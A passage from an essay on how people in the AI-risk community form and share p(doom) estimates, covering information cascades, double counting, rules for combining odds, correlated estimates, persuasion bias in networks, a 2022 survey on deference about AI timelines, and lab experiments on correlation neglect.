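Respect for the first person makes this worse. If everyone knows that Ann's hunches are even slightly more accurate than their own, Bob follows her regardless of his own hunch, and everyone in line acts on Ann's opinion alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their 2021 survey that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. People who are new to AI risk usually hear the best-known people's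 views first.

### Why stating a probability changes the mistake

Carol's choice hides her hunch because she has only two options. Suppose the three had instead stated the probability that moving was right, starting from 50%. Ann would have said 70%. Bob, with a favourable hunch, would have said 84%. Carol, with an unfavourable one, would have said 70%, and Dan could have seen from the drop that her hunch was against moving.

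Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, even a small difference in private information usually changes what they do, so later people can keep learning from them and no cascade forms. One exception is a model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, in which people can choose any point on a line but gain nothing unless they are exactly right, so they have reason to copy a predecessor who might have hit the target. Nobody is rewarded that way for a p(doom). A community whose members state probabilities, and understand what information each other's probabilities reflect, should be largely safe from cascades in the economists' sense.

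The second condition is the difficult one. Bob's 84% already includes Ann's hunch, so Carol should start from Bob's figure and ignore Ann's. Dan should start from Carol's figure and ignore the other two. This is easy in a line where everyone knows the order of speakers, but almost impossible at a conference.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled people who don't make this correction and instead treat every earlier statement as though it reflected only the speaker's private information. The third person then counts the first person's information twice, once from the first person and once inside the second person's statement, and the fourth counts it four times. The evidence from the first few people can outweigh everything that comes later, so that the group becomes certain of something false. This happened in 11% of the simulations of their main example, even though everyone's action fully revealed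 their beliefs and a rational group would always have reached the truth. Eyster and Rabin assumed only that people fail to think through how others' views were influenced by earlier statements, not that they believe others are ignorant of each other's views. Clarke suspects his readers of the same mistake.

The two failures leave a community in very different states:

| | Information cascade (rational people) | Double counting (naive people) |
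|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Choices, such as taking a job | Choices or stated probabilities |
| What goes wrong | Later people's own information reaches nobody | Listeners count early speakers' information repeatedly |
| How sure people become | Not very | Sometimes certain |
| Effect of modest new evidence | It can reverse the whole group | It barely moves anyone |

In the restaurant example that Eyster and Rabin take from Banerjee, a rational diner who sees 98 out of 100 people choose one restaurant is no more confident that it is the better one than if she had seen four out of six choose it. She knows that most of the 98 were following others. A naive diner treats the crowd's choices as nearly a hundred separate recommendations.

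Clarke's fear that people's views are too resilient therefore points to double counting. If a cascade were the main problem, people would mostly agree about p(doom) but readily change their minds when a good new argument appeared, because they would know that their agreement rested on little evidence.

Cascades can still happen when people state probabilities, because people round. Someone at 10% whose reading takes her to 12% will probably still say "about 10%", so her answer won't reflect what she read. If people mostly choose between 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, they have five options where Carol had two, and anyone whose private evidence is too weak to move her to the next option passes on none of it. Many responses to AI risk, such as changing careers or signing an open letter, are also yes-or-no choices. Newcomers who see that everyone they admire has made the same choice could be in a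 cascade about what to do, and could also be double counting when they estimate how likely catastrophe is.

### Agreement without copying

People can also give similar estimates without having copied each other. They may, for example, accept the same argument. If each of the newcomer's eight acquaintances had tested the essay's reasoning and accepted it, their agreement would be evidence that the reasoning has no obvious flaw. It would be much weaker evidence that the premises are true, since all eight took them from the essay.

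One way to tell whether people share an argument or have copied its conclusion is to see whether they can update their estimates on new evidence. Emrik described a person who throws out their own model and adopts a smarter person's estimate without understanding how it was reached. Their number may be a little more accurate afterwards, but they no longer know how to adjust it when they learn something new about the world. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deceptive AI, people who had accepted the argument could work out how to revise their 20%, while those who had copied the number would have to wait for the author to revise it.

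A group may also agree because of who joined it. In a comment on Clarke's post, Emrik cited a survey in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists may know something that others don't, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to take up the subject. The same applies to AI risk. Suppose 100 people study the question separately, 20 conclude that the danger is severe, and those 20 go to work on AI safety. A newcomer at an AI safety conference would hear 20 independently formed estimates, but would be badly misled if she took them for a fair sample. Asking each person where their number came from wouldn't help her, because all 20 could truthfully say that they had worked it out themselves.

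Finally, people may give an estimate in order to be accepted. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this from cascades in their 1992 paper, because groups that punish dissent, or whose members like to conform, become harder to shift as more people join in, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people follow it. Cotton-Barratt notes that a group may expect its members to hold a view as a condition of belonging. Someone who says "20%" for that reason may privately think 2%. An anonymous poll could reveal this, since people would have less reason to hide their own figure, but it would not reveal copying, because someone who sincerely adopted 20% from an essay will give the same answer in private.

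In practice these causes mix. A student might join an AI safety group because its arguments persuaded her, raise her estimate after hearing what its leaders think, and stop mentioning her remaining doubts because nobody else seems to have any. Even she might not know how much each cause contributed to her estimate of 20%.

### What goes wrong in long chains

Cotton-Barratt uses the term "social deferring" for when members of a group defer a lot to other members on some issue. Over-counting is one of several problems he describes with it.

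People at the end of a long chain of deference can exchange little information with whoever originated the view. He illustrates the general problem with Sarah, who defers to Aditi because Aditi has better judgement. Sarah may still decide badly if she can't explain her whole situation to Aditi, or if the right answer is too detailed for Aditi to pass on. In the extreme case, Sarah does what she imagines Aditi would advise, based on an article she once read. Someone who got a p(doom) of 20% from a friend of a friend of a researcher is in much the same position, unable to ask whether the 20% includes disempowerment or what would make the researcher change it.

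People in the group also can't tell how many people reached the view independently, so they don't know how much weight it deserves. The number may even be zero, as in Cotton-Barratt's extreme example, "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which a whole town professes to admire clothes that nobody has seen.

When people with independent views change their minds, the news takes time to reach everyone who defers to them. Someone who read only Robins's first article on his p(doom) may still be telling people "about 3%", though he has since moved to 17%. The AI Futures Project has had to add a note to its own correction, pointing readers to newer forecasts from April 2026. While an update is spreading, some people repeat the old figure and others the new one, so a listener may mistake one person's change of mind for a disagreement between two camps.

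The commenter who invented Jemima worried most about double counting. Cotton-Barratt replied that double counting was worrying but seemed to him less damaging overall than the effects of deferring on the person who does it. For example, people who forget that they got a belief from someone else may not notice when they know enough to stop deferring.

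## The arithmetic of double counting

Double counting can badly distort an estimate even when only three people are involved, though Cotton-Barratt may be right that most of the harm from deferring falls on the person who defers. Suppose Nina, Omar and Ruth all start with a p(doom) of 5% and define doom the same way. Nina studies experiments on deceptive AI systems and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her estimate to 13.6%.

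Omar studies how well AI companies have kept their safety promises, and Ruth studies past attempts to regulate dangerous technologies. Both find evidence as strong as Nina's, so they also report 13.6%. A listener who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and trusts all three should triple her odds three times. That gives 27 to 19, or 58.7%.

Suppose instead that Omar and Ruth studied nothing and took the figure from Nina. There is only one piece of evidence, so the listener should be at 13.6%. But she hears the same three reports as before, and if she treats them as separate, she will still end up at 58.7%, more than four times the correct figure. "Separate" here means that if we already knew whether a catastrophe was coming, one person's findings would not help us predict another's.

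Double counting can also make estimates too low. If the likelihood ratio of Nina's evidence had been one third, her estimate would have fallen from 5% to 1.7%, and a listener who counted the evidence three times would have ended up below 0.2%.

Partial copying, as when the party guest moved from 5% to 15% after hearing "20%", distorts estimates nearly as much as full copying. If another person at 5% hears both figures and treats them as independent judgements, she will infer likelihood ratios of 4.75 and about 3.35, and reach 46%. Even if the 20% deserves complete trust, she should go no higher than 20%.

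Usually the listener doesn't know whether people copied, and even a 10% chance of copying makes a large difference, because copying makes agreement much more likely. Suppose anyone who studies the question has a 60% chance of finding something worrying if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Three people working separately will all be worried 21.6% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 0.8% of the time if it isn't. If Omar and Ruth always copy Nina, those figures rise to 60% and 20%. If the listener initially gives copying a 10% chance, three worried reports should raise her estimate of catastrophe to 33%, compared with 58.7% if she were sure the three worked separately. She should also now think it 57% likely that Omar and Ruth copied. If she had initially given copying an even chance, her estimate of catastrophe should be only 17%.

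### Why separate agreement should count for more

The 58.7% is higher than any number Nina, Omar or Ruth reported. Many people would find that odd and average the three reports instead, which gives 13.6%. Emrik argued against averaging in a comment under Joey's post *Deference Culture in EA* (2022). Stefan Schubert had commented there that people should give their own beliefs the same weight as other people's when judging what an action will do, and Emrik thought this "Equal Weight View" had several problems.

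In Emrik's example, two equally rational people both start at odds of 1 to 6 on some claim, or about 14%. One of them finds evidence that takes him to 2 to 1, or 67%. He then meets the other, who has not seen his evidence but has independent evidence of her own, and she puts the odds at 1 to 2, or 33%. Her evidence tripled her odds, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. He should therefore triple his own odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, even though her estimate is lower than his. Splitting the difference would wrongly lower his estimate to 50%.

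The argument for 86% depends on her having separate evidence. If she had only seen part of what he saw, he would learn nothing new from her 33% and should stay at 67%. If both had seen exactly the same evidence and interpreted it differently, and he had no reason to think himself better at interpreting it, something near 50% would be sensible.

The philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, make the same case for letting an updated estimate be more extreme than any of the individual reports. They borrow an example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally good colleague, who worked it out independently, is 96% confident. The colleague's answer should make the first doctor surer, because it is very unlikely that both made a mistake and arrived at the same wrong dose. Averaging would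 instead make her slightly less sure. Multiplying their odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, gives odds of about 768 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues call this "synergy", meaning that the new estimate lies outside the range of the reported ones, which can never happen with averaging.

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying everyone's odds together, a rule they call Upco (for "updating on the credences of others"). The commenter who proposed this rule under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* was citing their paper, and thought of running a survey to see how far effective altruists depart from it. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut because the full calculation requires the listener to have an opinion in advance about how likely the other person is to report each possible figure, which someone who has just met a professor at a party doesn't have.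 The shortcut gives the correct answer if, for example, the chance of the other person reporting some probability is proportional to that probability when the claim is true, and to one minus that probability when the claim is false.

Under that assumption, a report of 50% is uninformative, and anything lower is evidence against the claim. The assumption fits the doctors' case but not p(doom), because Nina's estimate of 13.6% would count as evidence against doom even though she is worried about it.

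Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by moving what they call the break-even point, the report that should leave a listener's estimate unchanged. In their example, three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny, so a friend who says "80%" has told the others nothing, and one who says 70% has given them a reason to expect cloud. When people share a starting estimate, the corrected rule for *n* people is:

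new odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) ÷ (starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹

For Nina, Omar and Ruth this is (3/19)³ ÷ (1/19)², or 27/19, which is the 58.7% from before.

A listener can also set a separate break-even point for someone she considers biased. If a friend says 40% about every other new technology, then his saying 40% about AI gives her no reason to change her estimate, and his saying 20% is a reason to lower it. If her own estimate is 5% and he says 20%, she should lower hers to about 2%.

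Multiplying odds also treats everyone equally, since the result doesn't depend on who held which estimate. Easwaran and colleagues think this symmetry is the essence of equal weighting, and that philosophers have been too quick to equate equal weighting with averaging. So Emrik's example refutes averaging as a general rule, but not Schubert's claim that your own beliefs deserve no special weight.

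### When people share evidence

Multiplying works because, in the right conditions, it adds the other person's evidence to your own. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit the philosopher Franz Dietrich with showing this for opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose you and a friend both start with no idea how a coin is biased. You see 6 heads in 10 flips, and your friend sees 14 heads in 20 other flips. If you each give a probability to every possible bias, and you multiply your probabilities by your friend's, you get the probabilities you would have had after seeing 20 heads in 30 flips.

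But if your friend's 20 flips included your 10, the rule counts your 10 twice. You will be too sure of your answer because you are treating 20 flips as 30.

Easwaran and colleagues work through a similar mistake. A person who is 80% confident in a claim meets two people who are each 60% confident. If all three judgements are independent, she should move to 90%. But if the other two have already shared their judgements with each other and both now say 69%, treating those as independent will take her to 95%, the same as if she had met four people at 60%. She can get back to 90% by giving each of them a weight of one half, which in this rule means taking the square root of their odds before multiplying. If she thinks the partly dependent opinions of five people are worth three independent ones, she can give each a weight of three fifths. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether there is a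 simple general formula for choosing such weights.

When people check the same evidence independently, their agreement can't justify more confidence than that evidence supports. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who draw a coin from an urn, knowing that it is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time. Both think heads is 60% likely. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which can't be justified because neither kind of coin lands heads that often. They should instead combine their opinions about which kind of coin they drew. However many people say 60%, the estimate can then approach 67% but never pass it.

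The newcomer can treat the eight readers of the essay in the same way. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely if the essay's argument is sound and 5% likely if it isn't. After reading it, she thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as not, so her p(doom) is 12.5%. If one reader who is right about such arguments three times out of four tells her it is sound, she should move to about 16%. If all eight have checked it and say it is sound, and their errors are independent, she can be almost certain that it is and should move to about 20%. If they only copied the figure, she should stay at 12.5%. If she started at 5% and multiplied her odds for each of the eight reports of 20%, as if each were separate evidence, she would be over 99.9% sure of catastrophe.

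So Emrik's conclusion requires independent evidence as well as independent thinking. Most of what people know about AI risk comes from public papers, posts and news, and people who reach the same p(doom) from the same material have mainly confirmed one another's reading of it. For such a group, averaging will usually be closer to the truth than multiplying, though it will still give too little weight to private or unusual evidence.

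### Two people who keep comparing notes

Deference loops can make the error from double counting grow without limit. Suppose Nina and Omar both start at 5%, and each has separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which brings both to 13.6%. When they compare estimates, each should triple their odds again, to 9 to 19, or 32.1%, which is the correct estimate given their combined evidence.

Double counting begins if they meet again and each treats the other's new estimate as new evidence. Omar remembers that Nina was at 13.6% and now hears 32.1%. If he concludes that she has found more evidence with a ratio of 3, he will move to 58.7%, and so will she. If he has forgotten their earlier conversation, he may make a worse mistake by comparing her 32.1% with the 5% she started from, inferring a ratio of 9, and moving to 81%.

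| | Each counts the other's latest rise | Each counts the other's whole report | They exchange independent impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| After one conversation | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| After two | 58.7% | 81% | 32.1% |
| After three | 81% | 99.7% | 32.1% |

If they count only the latest rise, they will pass 99% after six conversations. Neither has learned anything about AI since the first.

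If they exchange independent impressions, Nina says 13.6% every time they meet. Omar already knows that figure, so he stays at 32.1%. They could also avoid the loop by reporting their all-things-considered beliefs, provided that each remembered that the other's 32.1% already included the evidence they had contributed. Two people who talk often can manage this, but it is much harder when the estimates pass through other people.

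People who average estimates can also double count, as Gertler's weather forecasters did, but their results stay within the range of the original estimates.

### What copying does to an average

Most people who summarise a list of p(doom) estimates average them rather than multiply their odds. Suppose ten people answer a poll. Nine take 50% from the same report, and the tenth works out 5% on her own. The average is 45.5%, but it falls to 27.5% if we count each source once.

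If instead nine people copied 5% and one worked out 50%, the average falls to 9.5%, while the average by source is still 27.5%. The median, often recommended because a few extreme answers can't distort it, is even further from 27.5% in both cases because it equals the copied figure.

In both polls nine out of ten people agree, but only two people made their own estimates, and those differ by a factor of ten. Copying therefore always makes agreement look stronger than it is. It makes the risk look higher if the copied figure is above the estimates people made for themselves, and lower if it is below them.

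When people hear estimates one at a time and average as they go, the result also depends on the order. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a person at 30% meets someone at 50% and moves to 40%, then meets someone at 80% and moves to 60%. If she had met them in the opposite order, she would have ended at 52.5%, and if she had met both at once, at 53.3%. Each new estimate gets half the weight, so the last one she hears matters most. If a copied estimate is common, it is also likely to be the last one she hears.

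### How many estimates a group is worth

Most people are somewhere between copying someone else's view entirely and making a fully separate judgement. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, *r*, between people's errors. If *r* is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error.

Suppose each person's error has the same variance, a measure of how widely errors spread. If the errors of *n* people are independent, the variance of their average is 1/*n* times as large as one person's. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, it is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times as large, because errors that point the same way don't cancel out. We can then ask how many fully independent estimates would have an average just as accurate. The answer is the effective number of estimates:

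effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent estimates, since 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6. Adding more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Here that limit is about 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | 200 estimates |
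|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice in conversation, makes 200 estimates worth fewer than ten.

The formula assumes that everyone's errors are the same size, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the listener takes a plain average. It also leaves out any bias that a whole field shares on every question, which averaging would not remove. Errors in p(doom) have to be measured against the estimate an ideal reasoner would give on the available evidence, which nobody knows. Forecasters can estimate *r* from hundreds of questions with known outcomes, but nobody can do this for p(doom). We also can't infer *r* from how closely the estimates agree, because people who are all correct also agree. The 0.6 above is therefore only an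 illustration.

Real groups don't satisfy the equal-correlation assumption, but the formula still works for a plain average if we use the average correlation between pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs. In the newcomer's case, both people in 28 of those pairs copied the same essay, so their errors match perfectly. If the other errors are independent, the average correlation is 28/45, or 0.62. If the newcomer averages all ten estimates, the result is as accurate as the average of about 1.5 independent ones. If she asks where each figure came from and counts the essay once, she has three independent estimates.

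The same correction works for odds in at least one case. If the strength of each person's evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve with the same width whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the right weight for each report is 1 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.5, the three reports from Nina, Omar and Ruth count as 1.5 separate ones, so the listener should reach 21.5%. That is much nearer to the 13.6% for pure copying than to the 58.7% for three separate reports.

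### Why well-connected people count for more

So far every copied report has counted the same, but in practice people hear some opinions far more often than others. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who talk repeatedly through a social network and fail to account for possible repetition in what they hear. They call this failure persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are.

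In a simple example, Vera is well known and talks to four people, who talk only to her. All five are equally good judges. Vera estimates 50% and each of the others estimates 5%, so the fair average is 14%. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with the average of their own and those they hear.

Averaging estimates is reasonable the first time people hear them. Vera starts at 50% and the other four people at 5%. She hears all of them, but they hear only her. After the first round, Vera is at 14%, the fair average of the five original estimates, and the others are at 27.5%. In the second round, she treats their four estimates of 27.5% as new information and rises to 24.8%. But her original 50% had half the weight in each of those estimates, so she is counting her own view four more times. The group eventually settles at 22.3%.

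Vera's original opinion has a weight of 5/13 (38%) in that result, when it should have had 20%. The others have 15% each. If one of them had held the 50% estimate and Vera had been at 5%, the group would have settled at 11.9%. The difference comes from who talks to whom, not from the quality of anyone's judgement. If people also gave more weight to those with better information, accuracy would count too, but Vera's connections would still give her extra influence.

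The effect is stronger if Vera never listens. Her four listeners go from 5% to 27.5%, then 38.75%, then 44.4%, and eventually reach 50%, where their own judgements no longer have any influence. This qualifies Emrik's hope that deference will do little harm as long as it passes only from senior to junior people. One-way deference prevents loops, but someone who hears the same p(doom) from one researcher on a podcast, in a post and at a conference may still move towards it three times.

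DeMarzo and colleagues also found that persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many issues line up along a single "left-right" spectrum. The same network passes on opinions about every issue, and people who talk often soon come to agree, so the longest-lasting disagreements on each issue are between the same groups, those that seldom talk to each other. If this happened among people who discuss AI, you could guess someone's p(doom) from their timelines or from whether they want to pause AI development, even if they had never thought about how these questions are related. Their views would seem to support one another only because they had heard all of them from the same people.

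## Evidence on who defers to whom

Vera had extra influence in the model because four people listened to her and to nobody else. To find out whether anyone has similar influence among effective altruists and rationalists, someone would have to ask them whose views they rely on. Only one published survey seems to have done this, and it was about AI timelines, not p(doom). *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong.

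### The 2022 survey

Clarke invited readers to take the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post in which he worried that everyone's timelines might come from about ten people. Anyone could answer. In October 2022, respondents ranked the three sources they deferred to most. They could name a person, a report or an organisation, or themselves if they relied on their own independent impression, but Clarke did not ask for their reasons.

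The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the bio anchors report. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the AI Futures Project), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky (who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy). Respondents named each of these four about twice as often as anyone further down, or more. Even if all 91 respondents had named Cotra, at most 45 could have named any one of these four, and at most about 22 could have named any one person further down.

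A simple count gives first and third choices equal weight, so Clarke also scored each name, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order a little, but "myself" and Cotra stayed well ahead, and the same four people followed them.

Clarke also saw that the names might overlap. He thought that some of these people had highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might be naming much the same view three times. He therefore grouped the answers:

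| Group | Answers in it |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano, the bio anchors report |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Yudkowsky, the institute itself |
| Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo alone |
| Inside view | The respondent's own independent impression |
| Everyone else | All other answers |

He attached no importance to the label "Open Philanthropy" and accepted that other groupings were possible. Under this grouping, the five people respondents named most often count as only three sources.

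That fits his earlier worry fairly well, although he was surprised by how many different people respondents named. He suspected that some people in the "everyone else" group defer to people in the other groups, in which case the tally overstates the number of separate sources. He also concluded that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had expected.

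Clarke had expected respondents to give more weight to the forecasting website Metaculus and to the surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, though he approved of the lower weight in both cases. He noted that many of the researchers in Grace's surveys seemed to have inconsistent views, and that forecasting isn't their job. But both sources pool many people's judgements, and respondents mostly deferred to a few individuals instead. A commenter pointed out that the research group Epoch had given Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety more weight than respondents did, and Cotra less.

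### What the survey can't show

The same people might have named others if asked whom they defer to on p(doom). Cotra's report is about when transformative AI could arrive, not about whether it would be catastrophic, so someone could easily rely on her for the date and on Yudkowsky for the danger. The answers are also four years old. People gave them the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many more people have joined the discussion since.

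The respondents chose to take part, and they had probably just read a post about deferring. The post may have prompted some of them to name Cotra, because one of its sample statements mentions her bio anchors report and in another the speaker says she just defers to "Ajeya". It is unclear how many of her mentions this accounts for, but it is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

A bigger problem is that the ranking doesn't show how much weight people gave each name. Two communities of 91 people could fill in the survey identically, with everyone listing "myself" first and Cotra second, but weight her estimate differently. Suppose people in the first community give her estimate 5% of the weight, people in the second give it 35%, and the rest goes to their own judgement. If everyone's own errors are independent and about as large as hers, the formula for the effective number of estimates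 makes the average worth about 73 independent estimates in the first community and about four in the second.

Clarke acknowledged this limit. He also asked how much effort someone must put into examining an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. A person who spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework could reasonably have answered "myself" or "Cotra". These were the two most common answers, so the vagueness affects the answers most respondents gave.

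Effective altruists and rationalists also admire people who have an inside view. More respondents claimed one than Clarke had expected, and he thought people who had one might have been keener to answer "because it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter added that this could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested that the results might really show "Who do people claim to defer to?" If so, people defer more than they reported, and the gap is probably largest among those who care most about thinking for themselves.

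### What people report about themselves

After the results came out, one LessWrong user who had taken the survey wrote that they couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view" but thought it likely, because at the time they had been too eager to claim one. They said they actually had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs" as from weighing evidence. Cotra had forecast 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo five or seven years, and the user wrote that "the vibes have trickled down to me". The user would give both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

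This is one person's recollection, but it describes something the survey would have missed. The respondent could have written "myself" in good faith, and might have given the same answer to anyone who asked where their timelines came from. The recollection also shows how a forecast can keep influencing someone who no longer thinks much of its method.

In a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Emrik, who had warned that people use technical reasons as excuses to defer, listed the people who had recently changed his timelines. He had moved towards later dates because of Matthew Barnett's argument that accumulated culture and technology, more than raw intelligence, explain why humans are so much more powerful than chimpanzees. He had moved towards earlier dates partly because he had noticed possible quick improvements in AI, and partly because several people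 had told him that AI was coming soon. Although few people would try as hard to trace their views, he admitted that he was inferring other people's reasons and probably forgetting some of those who had influenced him.

In one forum discussion, a participant attributed the belief that humanity's odds of survival are around 1% largely to Yudkowsky and MIRI, "with a lot of epistemic deference involved". Another thought this was overstated, citing a recent lunch they had attended with 10 to 15 people who all put p(doom) above 75%, including at least one person each from the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But the second participant agreed that a lot of the pessimism started at MIRI, and added that many of the guests had interacted or worked with MIRI at some point.

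The lunch doesn't show whether the guests copied MIRI's views. They may have reached their own views despite their contact with MIRI, or copied its views despite working for different employers. The organiser invited only people with a high p(doom), so the guests' agreement isn't evidence either way.

In another anecdote, a commenter under an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere recalled reviewing a draft article for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. The draft said that "many experts now think" current machine learning methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. The reviewer objected that "now" implied the number of such experts was growing, and the article cited no evidence for that. A senior figure at Anthropic, also commenting on the draft, insisted that it was growing and wanted to keep the line so as not to "lose such an important point to measurability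 bias". The article's writer admitted to having little data beyond some surveys, but trusted this person and others to know the state of the field, and left the sentence unsourced.

The author later disputed this account in the same discussion, saying that they had spoken to many more people than the one from Anthropic, that the claim was modest, and that the reviewer had said at the time it was probably right. They agreed that they should probably have added a footnote. The claim may well have been true, and it had more than one source, but the article's readers had no way of knowing that it rested on conversations, or with whom. Anyone who repeated it would have been passing on the impressions of a few insiders as a finding about experts in general.

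### Surveys of p(doom) that don't ask for sources

Nobody seems to have published a survey between 2024 and 2026 that asks effective altruists or rationalists where their p(doom) comes from, though some surveys have asked for the number. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Other people presumably defer to some of these attendees, so it would be especially useful to know how many attendees took their figures from each other. Outside the two communities, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about why they disagree, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

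Social influence may have affected the answers to an older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. One reader was puzzled because respondents seemed to give higher estimates than somewhat similar groups elsewhere. Rob Bensinger, who ran the survey, had suggested that people following the forum discussion "might have been anchored in some way by that discussion". They might also have given higher figures because they knew that he thought the risk was high. The reader remained unsure, and testing either explanation would require asking respondents what they had read before answering.

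The survey came about because someone offered to bet against Bensinger's claim about how high other people's p(doom) was. They never made the bet, but the challenger later wrote that he would have won it. If the challenger was right, Bensinger overestimated how pessimistic people in the field were, even though he worked in it and talked to them all the time. We should expect this if the most worried people also talk about their estimates most.

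A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposed measuring deference directly with a survey. It would ask effective altruists for their probability of some claim, show them the probability given by an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field or a layperson, and then ask for a new estimate. The change in their answers would show how far they defer and to whom. He thought the survey would be cheap to run.

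### Do listeners notice the overlap?

Deference doesn't lead to double counting if listeners account for it. In laboratory experiments at the University of Bonn, Enke and Zimmermann (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019) tested whether people do this. Participants, mostly students, guessed how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for more accurate guesses.

Four computers, A to D, each independently estimated a number that participants had to guess. Half the participants saw all four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and its average with each of B's, C's and D's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate and its average with B's can work out B's. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averaged those would guess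 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of all four numbers.

The median guess was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among people who saw the overlapping ones. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction that double counting predicts. Unclear instructions did not cause the difference, since Enke and Zimmermann explained how the averages worked and participants had to calculate some of them correctly in a quiz before they could begin. People who saw the overlapping estimates earned about €2.70 less than the other group, nearly half of what participants typically earned from their guesses.

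Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's error on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping numbers and 0.05 in the other. Most people in the first group were near 0 or 1, so they had largely either seen the problem or missed it entirely. Participants with better school grades and higher scores on an intelligence test made smaller errors on average. When the experimenters tripled the payments, participants spent longer on the tasks but did no better.

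We can apply the same scale to p(doom). Suppose an essayist says 20%. Three readers would each have said 5% on their own, but they average that with the essayist's figure and say 12.5%. The average of the four judgements people would have made on their own is 8.75%. A listener who averages the four stated figures gets 14.4%, and one who makes the median participant's error gets 12.6%.

Whether people made the mistake depended on how complicated the problem looked. The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, though in that version the average was itself the right answer. It came back when participants still had two computers but saw four numbers instead of two, even though the problem needed no extra arithmetic. It nearly disappeared again when participants did some tasks with separate estimates and some with overlapping ones, and knew each time which kind they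 had. A hint to think carefully about where the averages came from worked about as well. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people were able and willing to do the sums, but often didn't notice anything to correct.

They found the same error in a more natural setting, reported in the paper's appendix. They asked 151 people to predict how much the German economy would grow in 2012. Some read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read an article in which one of those institutes forecast 1.3%. The first article listed all the participating institutes, so an attentive reader could see that the joint forecast already took account of the 1.3%. The median prediction was 0.82% among people who read only the joint forecast and 1.1%, halfway between the two published figures, among people who read both. Of 56 people they asked afterwards, only seven suspected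 that the joint forecast hadn't properly included one of the institutes.

Psychologists have also found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether several independent sources supported it or several reports repeated one source, even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. So someone can understand double counting in principle and still do it. Results are more mixed for groups of people who learn from one another, and Enke and Zimmermann cite several such studies whose results fit less well with their own.

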